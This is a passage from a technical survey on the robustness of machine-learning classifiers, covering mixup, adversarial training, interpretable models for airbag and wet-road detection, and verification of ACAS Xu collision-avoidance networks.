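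The size of change covered can be tiny. If all mixing weights are equally likely, it is a third of the shortest input's length, multiplied by the smallest cosine of the angle between any training input and the direction in which the score rises fastest at that input. In a small network that Zhang, Deng and colleagues trained on 100 random points, that cosine was 0.06, which would give a size of about 2% of the shortest input's length. The approximation also relies on how the score behaves right at the training example. A one-step attack uses the same information, but a longer attack can exploit how the score changes further away. Zhang, Deng and colleagues claim protection only against small attacks and leave multi-step attacks as an open question.

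*Interpolated Adversarial Training* (Lamb, Verma and colleagues, 2019) compared mixup with adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10 when an attack could change each pixel value by up to 8 grey levels.

| Training method | No attack | One-step attack | 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.43% | 56.9% | 100.0% |
| Mixup | 3.25% | 32.6% | 99.3% |
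| Adversarial training | 12.32% | 41.9% | 54.9% |
| Adversarial training with mixup | 6.45% | 33.8% | 54.9% |

Under the 20-step attack, mixup gets almost no answers correct and does worse than adversarial training. Testing with only the one-step attack would be misleading, because mixup does better than adversarial training there.

Later results are broadly similar. In *The Power of Many*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a mixup network got 6.2% of CIFAR-10 images right under a multi-step attack, compared with 0.4% for an ordinary network. On images of house numbers, mixup did worse, with 1.4% compared with 9.8% for ordinary training.

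They also tested how much of mixup's effect comes from its soft labels, which divide the probability between classes. With soft labels, the mixup network got 21.1% of CIFAR-10 images right under a one-step attack. Without them it got 3.9%, slightly less than the ordinary network's 4.6%, so blending the inputs alone did not improve robustness in that test. *S²-FracMix* (2026) compares six variants of mixup, and even a one-step attack caused errors on 73% to 88% of images.

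### When a blend lands on a real example

Blending can also produce training examples with wrong labels. Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, show an even blend of a handwritten 1 and a handwritten 5 that looks like an 8. Mixup labels it half "1" and half "5", although the training data contain similar images labelled "8". They call this conflict manifold intrusion, where the manifold is the set of all valid inputs.

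The conflict is provably unavoidable once a blend of two classes is itself a valid input. A valid input has one correct label, but mixup divides the label between two classes, so no classifier can match both labels. Training on both can make the network fit the original examples less well. The problem doesn't require a third class. On the line, an even blend of 2 and 8 is 5, labeled half "reject", although 5 is an accepted training point.

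Guo and colleagues compared ordinary training with mixup at its default setting on eight image datasets. Mixup increased the error on four of them, including MNIST (from 0.52% to 0.57%) and a reduced version of ImageNet (from 53.0% to 54.9%). Their proposed correction, AdaMixUp, adds a component that chooses a range of weights for each pair of images and a detector that learns to tell blends from real images. Training steers the choice towards ranges whose blends the detector can recognise as artificial.

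AdaMixUp had a lower error than ordinary training and mixup on all eight datasets. On CIFAR-100, the error was 25.6% with ordinary training, 21.1% with mixup and 21.0% with AdaMixUp, but 24.8% when Guo and colleagues removed the component of AdaMixUp that recognises blends. However, AdaMixUp fills little of the gap between examples, because the ranges it learned covered, on average, only 0.4% to 3.5% of the possible weights. On MNIST, nearly all blends were close to half and half, which leaves most of the segment between each pair of examples without training.

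The higher errors on four datasets could also mean that the default blending was too strong. *GenLabel* (2022) gives more direct evidence of intrusion, because removing only the blends that collided with a third class improved accuracy on several real datasets. *inversedMixup* (2026) reports intrusion in text as well. It turns blends of two sentences' numerical representations back into sentences and uses a language model to judge whether the mixed label fits. Intrusion was more common when the two sentences had similar weights in the blend.

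Intrusion may be less of a problem for photographs. *Embedding Space Interpolation Beyond Mini-Batch, Beyond Pairs and Beyond Examples* (2023) measured how close blends of CIFAR-100 images came to other classes in a network's embedding space. The distance was similar for five blending methods, possibly because most blends fall in the empty space between classes. If so, fewer blends would have wrong labels, but the network would train on many inputs it will never receive.

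Another correction is to blend only examples that are close together. *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022) tests this on two classes that form interlocking spirals. A long segment between two points on one spiral can cross the other spiral, and mixup would then give points on the second spiral the first spiral's label. With a suitable limit on distance, the error was significantly lower than with ordinary mixup. Short segments follow a curved class more closely, but they can't train the model across a wide gap.

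Blends can change the fit to the original examples even without intrusion. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives a case with two input values, where 25% of the examples at one value and 75% at the other are positive. Ordinary logistic regression reproduces these shares exactly, but the same model trained with mixup doesn't. According to *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021), a sufficiently flexible classifier trained with mixup still fits the original labels under mild conditions, though not on every dataset.

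### Searching for the worst input nearby

Adversarial training looks for errors around each example instead of between examples. If θ stands for the network's weights, L for its loss and ε for the largest allowed change, the objective is

minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where the size of δ is at most ε

The inner part of adversarial training finds the change δ that most increases the loss on an example x with label y. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed example. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes the standard procedure, which is to attack each training image and then train on the result as if it were an ordinary image. Kantchelian and colleagues' adversarial boosting applies the same idea to decision trees.

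Mixup is closely related to adversarial training. *MixUp as Directional Adversarial Training* (Archambault, Mao and colleagues, 2019) proves that mixup is equivalent to moving an example towards another one while keeping its original label. For instance, suppose mixup blends an "accept" example at 5 with a "reject" example at 8 to get 5.9, labelled 70% "accept". Training on this point has the same average effect as labelling it "accept" 70% of the time and "reject" otherwise. When the label is "accept", the model is training on the example at 5, moved 0.9 towards 8. Mixup picks the direction by drawing another example at random, whereas adversarial training searches for the most harmful direction. Random noise can't replace that search because it hardly ever points towards the boundary.

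The search takes a lot of computation, whereas mixup adds almost none. Lamb and colleagues used seven-step attacks and trained on both the original and the attacked images, so each update took about nine forward-and-backward passes through the network instead of one.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unmodified inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from a public leaderboard with ordinarily trained ones. The leaderboard tests each model with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. The last column covers only the 90 models for which Bunzel found the accuracy of an ordinarily trained model with exactly the same architecture.

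| Images and largest change | Average accuracy, no attack | Average accuracy under attack | Average loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 grey levels per pixel value | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, straight-line distance of 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8 grey levels per pixel value | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4 grey levels per pixel value | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

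The CIFAR-10 model most robust to changes of 8 grey levels classifies 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.3% of attacked images correctly, while the best ordinary model classifies 99.5% of unaltered images correctly. A stronger attack could lower the 75.3% figure. The remaining errors probably aren't inevitable, because Yang and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10 classes are far apart.

The protection is also limited to changes of about the size used in training. Lamb and colleagues trained a smaller network against changes of 8 grey levels. It mislabelled 75% of test images when they allowed changes of 10 grey levels and 98.5% when they allowed 20.

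Adversarial training addresses fragility around the training examples, so it can miss a gap between them. In the line example, the model that rejects everything between 2.5 and 3.5 gives every training point a robust radius of at least 0.5. A search within 0.4 of each point finds no errors, so adversarial training does not push the model to close the gap. An even blend of 2 and 4 is 3, which falls inside the gap and exposes it. Mixup addresses gaps along the segments between examples, but it can miss fragility around the examples themselves. The model that relies on one pixel fits every blend, yet a search that may change pixels by 0.02 finds its weakness immediately.

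The two methods can be combined by blending attacked images with each other and ordinary images with each other. In Lamb and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, this recovered most of the lost accuracy without increasing the error under the 20-step attack. On images of house numbers, it cut the error on ordinary images from 6.1% to 3.5% but raised the error under attack from 53.5% to 58.4%.

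## An airbag trigger and a wet-road detector built from simple models

Another way to deal with gaps is to use a model simple enough that a person can inspect its behaviour between training examples. Two groups of engineers built such models for cars. One model determines whether to fire an airbag, and the other uses the sound of the tyres to determine whether the road is dry.

An airbag deployment cannot be undone, and the system cannot wait for more evidence before deciding. *Learning Verifiable Ensembles for Classification Problems with High Safety Requirements*, by Nusser, Otte and colleagues, gives 15 to 30 milliseconds as the time for triggering in a front crash, and a late airbag can cause severe injuries. If "fire" is the accepted label, a wrong acceptance sets off the airbag in ordinary driving, and a wrong rejection leaves it folded in a crash. Either error can be fatal. Lugner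 (2025), who studied systems that activate before an unavoidable collision, considers it crucial to avoid wrong activations entirely.

### A support vector machine where there are no data

Nusser, Otte and Hauptmann (2007), in *Learning Binary Classifiers for Applications in Safety-Related Domains*, plot the answers of a support vector machine with two inputs. It separates the training examples acceptably but changes its answer in an area that contains no data. The model's formula suggests one way this can happen. The score of an input x is

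s(x) = b + Σ cᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)

Each stored training example xᵢ adds a bump to the score, upwards if its label is "accept" and downwards if it is "reject". A larger γ makes the bumps narrower. Far from all the examples, the bumps fade to almost nothing, so the constant b alone decides the label.

Suppose the accepted examples are at 0 and 6, the rejected ones are at −6, 12 and 18, and γ is 1. A support vector machine that fits every label then sets b to −0.2, because rejected examples outnumber accepted ones. The score at 3 is also about −0.2, and the model rejects everything from about 1.3 to 4.7, although no rejected example lies between 0 and 6. With γ = 0.05, the bumps are wider, the score at 3 is about 1.25, and the model accepts everything between 0 and 6. An engineer can correct γ after seeing a graph of the score, but nobody can draw such a graph for 30 inputs.

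### Four small models for the airbag

The airbag data had 30 inputs and about 40,000 data points, but the points came from only 40 standardised crash tests. Forty crashes are too few to show that a model is safe by counting its errors. Even if a model handled 40 new crashes without a mistake, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence.

The remedy is an ensemble of support vector machines that each use only two or three inputs, so that experts can look at a picture of each one. Nusser, Otte and Hauptmann (2008), in *Interpretable Ensembles of Local Models for Safety-Related Applications*, build it as follows:

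1. Choose a preferred class, which no model in the ensemble may misclassify. For the airbag this is "don't fire".
2. Train small models on different pairs of inputs, with a much heavier penalty for errors on the preferred class. Keep the model that catches the most examples of the other class.
3. Set aside the examples it caught and train the next model on the rest. Stop when nothing is left to catch or another model doesn't help.
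4. Fire if at least one of the models says "fire".

An artificial dataset with three inputs illustrates this. One class has 100 examples around the origin, and the other has 50 around each of the points (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The class at the origin is the preferred one. The first model uses inputs 1 and 2 and misses 53 of the other class's 150 examples. Most of these must come from the cluster at (0, 0, 1), which overlaps the preferred class when input 3 is left out. A second model, which uses inputs 2 and 3, reduces the misses to four. The ensemble makes no errors on the preferred class.

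Errors on the preferred class count ten times as much as other errors in this example. When Nusser and colleagues lowered the factor to four, the ensemble missed only one example, but it became more likely to misclassify new examples of the preferred class.

Using only two inputs at a time fails if the three outer clusters are the preferred class instead, because they overlap with the class at the origin in every two-input picture. Nusser and colleagues solved this by adding a fourth input, which a small neural network computes from inputs 2 and 3. A single model using input 1 and the new input then made four errors, all on the class at the origin. But one axis of its picture now combines two measurements, which is harder for an expert to judge.

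Engineers knew that the crashes in the airbag data fell into two types with different signals, so Nusser and colleagues built two models for each type. Each model takes two inputs, and together the four use only six of the 30 available. They triggered the airbag in every crash that required it and never when they shouldn't have.

Another method arranged the models in a tree, where each model handles only the inputs that earlier ones pass to it. Without information about crash types, it needed ten models and still missed some data points that required the airbag, all from the second crash type.

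Nusser and colleagues didn't compare the ensemble with a single model that uses all 30 inputs, so how much accuracy the ensemble loses on the airbag data is unknown. The four misses in the artificial example are a measured loss, but only on the data used to build the models.

### What an expert can see in the pictures

The airbag fires if any of the four models outputs "fire", so an expert who has approved the "fire" area in each picture has approved every input that triggers the airbag. Missed crashes are harder to check for than wrong deployments, because the airbag stays folded only if all four models output "don't fire", and no single picture shows where that happens. A gap in one picture may be harmless because another model covers it.

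Each picture also leaves out 28 inputs. If a model outputs "fire" at a point in its picture, it does so whatever the values of those 28 inputs, and most combinations of those values never occur in the data. The experts have to know that the two visible inputs are enough to justify firing.

In *Robust Learning in Safety-Related Domains*, Nusser (2009) argues that inspection can guarantee the learned solution is correct, because experts who spot unwanted behaviour can change the settings or pick a different small model. This guarantee depends on how well the experts know the right answer in areas without data.

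Real restraint systems also have more than two possible responses. For example, a front airbag may inflate to 70% or 100%, and a mild crash may need only the belt tensioners. In *Verifiable Ensembles of Low-Dimensional Submodels for Multi-class Problems with Imbalanced Misclassification Costs*, Nusser, Otte and Hauptmann (2009) warn that the usual ways of combining two-class models can produce contradictory decisions. They avoid this by ranking the classes by how serious it is to misclassify each one.

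### Listening for a dry road

In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions*, Burton, Kurzidem and colleagues examined a detector that uses microphones in a car's wheel housings. It decides from the tyre noise, in real time, whether the road is dry, meaning that nothing lies between the tyre and the road surface. The car uses the result to adjust its suspension or spoiler, for example.

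A false "dry" is dangerous because the car is driven as if it had more grip than it does, while a false "not dry" only makes the car more cautious than necessary. The detector therefore outputs "not dry" when its predictions conflict, and it combines data from several microphones and several moments before it outputs "dry". An airbag trigger has no such safe default, since failing to deploy the airbag in a crash can be fatal.

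In an earlier version, the car's control system limited the effect of the detector's output, so errors mattered less. The engineers wanted to loosen those limits to get more benefit from the detector. This led to a formal requirement, under the car industry's safety standard, that the detector must not report "dry" when the road is not dry.

The detector is a prototype classifier, which compares an input with a few typical examples, called prototypes. It first turns the sound into a row of features. Training produces prototypes for "dry" and "not dry" and pushes them apart. There is a single "dry" prototype, p, and the engineers set a distance threshold, r, around it. The detector accepts a sound with features x as dry if

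‖x − p‖ ≤ r

A polynomial, also fitted during training, moves p to suit the current driving context.

At any fixed setting, the accepted set is a ball around p, so it has no gaps. If two sounds are both within r of p, every weighted average of their features is too:

‖λx + (1 − λ)y − p‖ ≤ λ‖x − p‖ + (1 − λ)‖y − p‖ ≤ r

This rules out separate pieces, holes and fjords. The robust radius is also easy to calculate. If r is 2, a dry sound at a distance of 0.5 from the prototype has a robust radius of 1.5, and a wet one at a distance of 3 has a robust radius of 1. The wet sound's radius matters more for safety, because it measures how far the sound of a wet road is from being classified as dry.

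### What the engineers gained and lost

The prototypes have the same form as the features of a recorded sound, so experts could check whether they were plausible. Burton and colleagues also found no part of the feature space where a small change could cause a drastic change in the output. They could therefore study the effect of one factor at a time, such as tyre tread depth, and run significantly fewer field tests.

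The engineers needed to reduce the number of tests because tyres, road surfaces and the air that carries the sound vary in too many combinations. For tyre dimensions, they tested only the smallest and largest sizes. The shape of the accepted set doesn't fully justify this, because the rejected sounds surround it and a path between two of them can pass through it. Suppose the detector accepts a sound as "dry" if it is within a distance of 2 from the "dry" prototype. On a wet road, one feature might be 3 below the prototype with the smallest tyre and 3 above it with the largest. The detector would reject both sounds, but a medium-sized tyre could produce a sound that matches the prototype and is accepted as "dry". Testing only the extremes is safe if the sounds from the sizes in between stay outside the accepted set, which the engineers have to know from the physics or from measurements.

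The main drawback was weak generalisation. With only one prototype for dry roads, there was a noticeable trade-off between safety and performance. Adjusting the prototype to the context helped, but not enough for new types of road surface. A second "dry" prototype with its own ball might cover such a surface, but would leave a gap if the two balls didn't touch.

The adjustment also introduced a risk, because in some situations it moved the "dry" prototype slightly towards the sounds of roads that weren't dry. Suppose the prototype is at 0, the threshold is 2 and a wet road produces a sound at 3. If the prototype moves to 1.2, the wet sound is only 1.8 away, and the detector calls it dry. The accepted set still has no gaps, but it has shifted to include the sound of a wet road.

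Even a ball in the right place can be too large. Suppose dry sounds vary by up to 3 either way in one feature but only by 0.5 in the others. A ball that covers the full range of the first feature needs a radius of 3, and it extends just as far in every other direction. With two features, its area is about five times that of the box containing the dry sounds, and with ten features, its volume is about 25,000 times the box's. Nearly all of the ball is then an unsupported region, and the detector classifies any wet sound inside the ball as dry. A smaller threshold would exclude more of these sounds but also reject more dry roads.

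Burton and colleagues note that distance to the prototype doesn't account for how features relate to each other and doesn't fully measure the detector's uncertainty. They propose adding a separate check to detect unfamiliar sounds while the car is driving.

### An untested claim about attacks

Burton and colleagues suggest that the detector may also be much less susceptible to adversarial attacks than a neural network, but they did not test this. Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks*, had tested related classifiers on handwritten digits. The table gives the median size of the smallest change to an image that caused a misclassification in any of their attacks. Images that were already misclassified count as a change of size zero.

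| Model | Correct without attack | Straight-line distance | Largest change to any pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99% | 1.5 | 0.12 |
| Adversarially trained network | 99% | 1.5 | 0.38 |
| One prototype per digit | 83% | 1.5 | 0.11 |
| 128 prototypes per digit | 95% | 2.1 | 0.19 |
| One prototype per digit, learned distance | 88% | 0.5 | 0.03 |

With one prototype per digit, the plain version was about as easy to fool as the ordinary network and much less accurate. With more prototypes, it became harder to fool. The version that learned its own measure of distance was the easiest to fool, although it was more accurate than the plain one with the same number of prototypes. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that it keeps a wide margin in its transformed space, but that small changes to the image can become large ones there. The wet-road detector uses ordinary distance, but between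 features computed from sound, so small changes to the sound could also become large changes in the features.

It isn't necessary to rely on attacks, because the robust radius of a prototype classifier can be computed exactly if it uses straight-line distance. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, give efficient methods for doing so when the nearest prototype decides the label. With one correct prototype w and one wrong prototype v, the boundary between them is flat, and the radius at z is

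(‖z − v‖² − ‖z − w‖²) / (2‖w − v‖)

If w is (0, 0), v is (4, 0) and z is (1, 3), this gives 1. An older and simpler bound, half the difference between the two distances, guarantees only 0.54. The calculation for the wet-road detector is even simpler: the difference between the distance and the threshold.

That figure describes changes to the features, but an attacker or a passing lorry changes the sound. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) prove in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* that if the step that computes the features has a Lipschitz constant of L near an input, a robust radius of ε in the features guarantees a radius of ε/L in the input. With L = 10, a radius of 1.5 in the features would guarantee only 0.15 in the sound. Without a limit on L, the radius in the features guarantees nothing about the sound, and there could even be gaps between the sounds that the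 detector accepts.

### Why this is harder with images

Both designs depend on having only a few inputs, which engineers understand. The 784 pixels of a handwritten digit form 306,936 pairs, and an expert would learn very little from a picture of how a model uses one pair. Prototypes don't transfer easily either, as Voráček and Hein report that prototype classifiers based on ordinary pixel distance are not competitive on CIFAR-10.

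Engineers can put a deep network in front of the prototypes to compute better features, but they have to control how much the network amplifies small changes to its input. Khan and colleagues trained such a network on handwritten digits with a penalty for amplifying random noise. It kept about 53% accuracy when a many-step attack could change each pixel by up to 0.2, while the networks without the penalty failed almost completely. The training checks amplification only at sampled points, so this measured accuracy doesn't prove that the network is robust.

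## An aircraft collision-avoidance network checked between table entries

Even when a network is too complicated for a person to inspect, a program may be able to prove what it does between its training points. A standard test case is ACAS Xu, a system that steers unmanned aircraft away from other aircraft. EUROCAE's *Minimum Operational Performance Standard (MOPS) for ACAS Xu* (2020), from a European body that sets standards for aviation equipment, describes its algorithms. Once a second, ACAS Xu issues one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", which lets the aircraft stay on course, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3. The choice depends on seven inputs:

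- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the direction of the intruder
- the intruder's heading
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft are no longer separated in altitude
- the previous advisory

For every situation on a grid, engineers calculate the expected cost of each advisory in advance and store it in a lookup table. In flight, the system picks the advisory with the lowest expected cost. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes five tables, one for each previous advisory. Each table covers almost 90 million situations and takes 944 megabytes, for a total of about 4.7 gigabytes. A recent flight computer has 512 megabytes of memory, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026).

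Neural networks can approximate the table in far less space. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that 45 networks totaling under 3 megabytes could replace an early table of over 2 gigabytes. Each network covers one previous advisory and one of nine values of the time input. It takes the other five inputs, has 300 hidden units and gives a score for each advisory.

The training points are the table's grid points. Each has a calculated label, so engineers can check the network on all of them. They can therefore ask exactly what the network does between grid points.

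### What counts as correct between two entries

An aircraft is nearly always between table entries. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) presents HCAS, a simplified open-source version of ACAS Xu. Its table has entries for distances of 7,000 and 9,000 feet but none in between, and both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second. Approaching head-on, they cover those 2,000 feet in five seconds, so about five advisories in a row depend on how the system handles distances between entries.

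Descriptions of the original system disagree about how it chooses an advisory between table entries. Christensen and colleagues write that it averages the costs of the surrounding entries, but Boniol and colleagues write that it uses the nearest entry. The two rules can give different advisories. Suppose the costs of "strong left", "weak left" and "clear of conflict" are 0, 1 and 10 at one entry and 10, 1 and 0 at the next. Using the nearest entry always gives "strong left" or "clear of conflict". Halfway between the entries, however, the average costs are 5, 1 and 5, so "weak left" has the lowest cost. A network that advises "weak left" at that point has a gap there only if the specification is the nearest-entry rule.

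### Proving a property for every input in a region

Katz and colleagues' verifier, Reluplex, searches a continuous region of inputs for one that breaks a stated property. If there is none, the property holds for the whole region, including the inputs between table entries.

Reluplex works on networks with ReLU units, each of which passes its input on unchanged when active and outputs zero when inactive. For any one combination of active and inactive units, the network is linear, and a standard algorithm, the simplex method, can answer the question. But 300 units have about 10⁹⁰ combinations, so Reluplex has to avoid checking most of them.

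For example, a tiny network might have one input x and two units, one receiving x and the other −x, and add their outputs. Suppose we want to prove that the network's output stays below 0.5. If x is between 0 and 0.4, the first unit's input is never negative and the second's is never positive, so the output is x, which is at most 0.4, and we don't need to check separate cases. If x is between −0.4 and 0.4, either unit may be active. Reluplex can then split the problem at zero, much as VoTE splits regions for tree ensembles, and the output is at most 0.4 in both halves.

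On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10% of the units often determined the state of all the others. Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, and the table lists eight of them.

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores below a fixed limit (low scores are better) | 45 | Proved for 41 in 110 hours, out of time for 4 |
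| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proved for all, in 8 and 3 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Proved in 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | Out of time |
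| If the vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |
| A nearby intruder causes a "strong left" even after a "weak right" | 1 | Proved in 28 hours |

Someone still has to judge whether a counterexample is a real error. Katz and colleagues judged the 35 failures of the second property acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. The failure after "weak left" was a real error, because the network's output did not match the table. Simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy, and the engineers planned to retrain the network.

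Reluplex can also establish robust radii. Katz and colleagues applied it to five inputs to one network, allowing all five numbers in each input to change by up to a fixed amount. For three of the inputs, the advisory provably stayed the same under changes of up to 0.1. For the other two, it provably stayed the same up to 0.025 but could change at 0.05, so their robust radii lie between those values. The longest of these proofs took four hours.

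The proofs have a technical weakness, because Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding error but couldn't guarantee that it never affected a result.

Later verifiers are much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes 186 combinations of these properties and networks and limits verifiers to 116 seconds on each.

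### Weak agreement where the aircraft has to turn

Proofs of selected properties don't show how closely the networks follow the table. For each previous advisory, Boniol and colleagues compared one network with the table at the grid points. They separated situations where the table gives "clear of conflict" from those where it requires a turn.

| Network | Agreement where the table gives "clear of conflict" | Agreement where the table requires a turn |
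|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.8% | 57.4% |
| 2 | 96.6% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 92.3% | 68.5% |
| 4 | 98.5% | 59.6% |
| 5 | 98.2% | 59.9% |

If 95% of situations were clear of conflict, the first network would agree with the table about 96% of the time overall, and that average would hide its disagreement in more than two fifths of the situations that require a turn. Boniol and colleagues attribute the difference in agreement to the shape of the regions. "Clear of conflict" covers large, uniform areas, while the turns occupy narrow areas with complicated boundaries.

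These errors occur at the grid points, so the networks are not interpolating classifiers. The percentages don't show how dangerous the errors are, because a weak left turn in place of a strong one counts the same as a turn in the wrong direction. Some of the disagreement may come from a change in the table. The networks learned from an early version, and Boniol and colleagues' table has ten values for the time input where the networks have nine.

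### Boxes and a safety net

If engineers know where a network is wrong, they can keep the table for those places. Damour, de Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, call the part they keep a safety net. They build it as follows:

1. Divide the input space into boxes whose edges are neighbouring table values.
2. List the advisories that the table gives at the corners of each box. These are the allowed advisories for that box.
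3. Find every advisory that the network can give anywhere in the box.
4. If all of these are allowed, leave the box to the network. If any isn't, or if the verifiers can't decide, store the box and its table entries.
5. In flight, check whether the current input is in a stored box. If it is, use the table entries. Otherwise, use the network.

One box in the HCAS grid covers distances of 7,000 to 9,000 feet, directions of 0 to 9 degrees and relative headings of 171 to 180 degrees, so the intruder is almost straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. If the table and the network both give "strong left" at all eight corners, the test requires the network to give "strong left" everywhere inside the box.

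The lead is the amount by which the network ranks "strong left" above the best alternative. A fast verifier calculates a range that is guaranteed to contain every value of the lead in the box but may be too wide. If the range were 0.1 to 0.9, the box would pass. Suppose the range is instead −0.2 to 0.9, which is inconclusive. A slower, exact verifier then searches the box and finds a lead of −0.05 at 8,100 feet, 4 degrees and 176 degrees, where the network gives "clear of conflict".

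That input lies in a gap in the accepted set for "strong left", and a test of the eight corners would miss the gap. The box therefore goes into the safety net, and the system uses the table whenever an intruder is inside the box. Storing the box's position takes six numbers, or 24 bytes.

The test is less strict when a box's corners have different advisories. Suppose the table gives "strong left" at 7,000 feet and "weak left" at 9,000. Both advisories are then allowed throughout the box, so a network that switched back and forth between them as the intruder approached would pass. This affects the 13% of boxes in Damour and colleagues' table that have more than one allowed advisory. The test can also be too strict, because it would reject the "weak left" that averaging gave in the earlier example.

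Damour and colleagues checked 304,000 boxes for each of three sets of networks. The fast verifier, DeepPoly, took about 15 minutes per set. Reluplex and another exact verifier, Planet, took between 48 and 63 hours on the boxes that DeepPoly left undecided. The positions of the failed boxes took up 974 kilobytes for networks of Katz and colleagues' design, which at 24 bytes each is about 13% of the boxes. For the two new designs, they took up about 4 kilobytes, or fewer than one box in a thousand. (Christensen and colleagues give larger figures for the new designs' safety nets, 162 and 39 kilobytes.)

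They kept the number of boxes manageable by fixing both speeds and setting the time input to zero. They argue that these speeds are usually the worst case, but the proof doesn't cover other speeds. With variable speeds there would be almost 37 billion boxes, and the exact checks would take more than six centuries at the same rate.

### Checking points instead of boxes

In 2026, Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for HCAS and for VCAS, a similar system that advises aircraft to climb or descend. They ran each network at every grid point, instead of checking boxes, and stored the correct advisory wherever the network was wrong. In flight, the system rounds its input to the nearest grid point, then uses the stored advisory if there is one and the network if there isn't.

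| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share of points the network gets wrong | 0.35% | 2.23% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the stored points | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total memory | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Training time | 77 hours | 269 hours |
| Time per advisory on an ordinary processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

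Checking points is much faster than checking boxes because it only requires running the networks. At the speeds in the table, one processor could check every HCAS point in under a minute and every VCAS point in about half an hour. The result is correct at every grid point even if the network is poor, because a worse network only makes the stored list longer.

Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with at least 4 gibibytes for a full ACAS X table. This comparison favors the safety nets, because the full table covers far more situations and stores a score for every advisory, while the safety nets reproduce only the final advisory. A list of final advisories, with one byte per grid point, would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, which is less than either safety net. Christensen and colleagues estimate that better encoding would shrink the VCAS safety net to about 20 MiB,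 but a list with half a byte per point would take only 17 MiB. The networks therefore save no memory for these simplified systems.

They might do so for the real system, which is much larger. HCAS fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second, while the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds up to about 1,000. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a full version would have about 1.2 billion grid points per network, and they warn against treating their sizes as estimates for a certified system. They leave a guarantee for the continuous space between grid points to future work.

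### Rounding every input to the grid

Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, proposed rounding inputs to grid points as an alternative to verifying the continuous network. The system computes f(q(x)) instead of f(x), where q(x) is the grid point nearest to x, so the network never receives an input between grid points. The advisory is the same throughout the cell around each grid point, so checking that point checks the whole cell.

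They tried this on a version of HCAS with variable speeds, which has 860,672 grid points for each network. Running their larger network on all of them took 0.87 seconds on one processor core. ReluVal, a verifier for continuous networks, took 171 seconds on several cores to check a single property of the same network. Running the network on each grid point also avoids the problem with rounded arithmetic, since engineers can use the same program that will run on the aircraft.

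Even so, it is easy to check too few points. The property that Jia and Rinard tested covers intruder directions from −0.4 to −0.14 radians, and they count 60 grid points in that region. But grid directions are about 0.157 radians apart, so a direction of −0.4 rounds to −0.47, outside the region. By their own definition, the points at −0.47 should be checked too, which would bring the total to 90. Checking the whole grid avoids this mistake and still takes less than a second.

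Rounding doesn't correct errors at the grid points. Jia and Rinard's larger network disagreed with the table at 1.5% of these points, and rounding spreads each error across a whole cell, so Christensen and colleagues combine rounding with stored corrections. Rounding also creates sudden changes halfway between entries. With entries at 7,000 and 9,000 feet, the system treats an intruder at 7,990 feet as if it were at 7,000, and one at 8,010 as if it were at 9,000. Jia and Rinard cite earlier simulations in which using the nearest table entry still gave effective advice.

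### Compressing the table exactly

Boniol and colleagues turn the table into a binary decision diagram instead of using a network. The diagram is a chart of yes-or-no questions in which identical branches merge. For the rule "y is true, and so is x or z", a full tree needs seven questions to cover every case. A diagram that asks about y first needs only three, because the answer is "no" whenever y is false.

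In the ACAS Xu diagrams, each question is about one of 30 binary digits that identify a grid point. Many branches merge because large areas of the table have the same advisory. Reordering the questions also cut their number from 902,180 to 483,638 for the table used after a "strong right" advisory.

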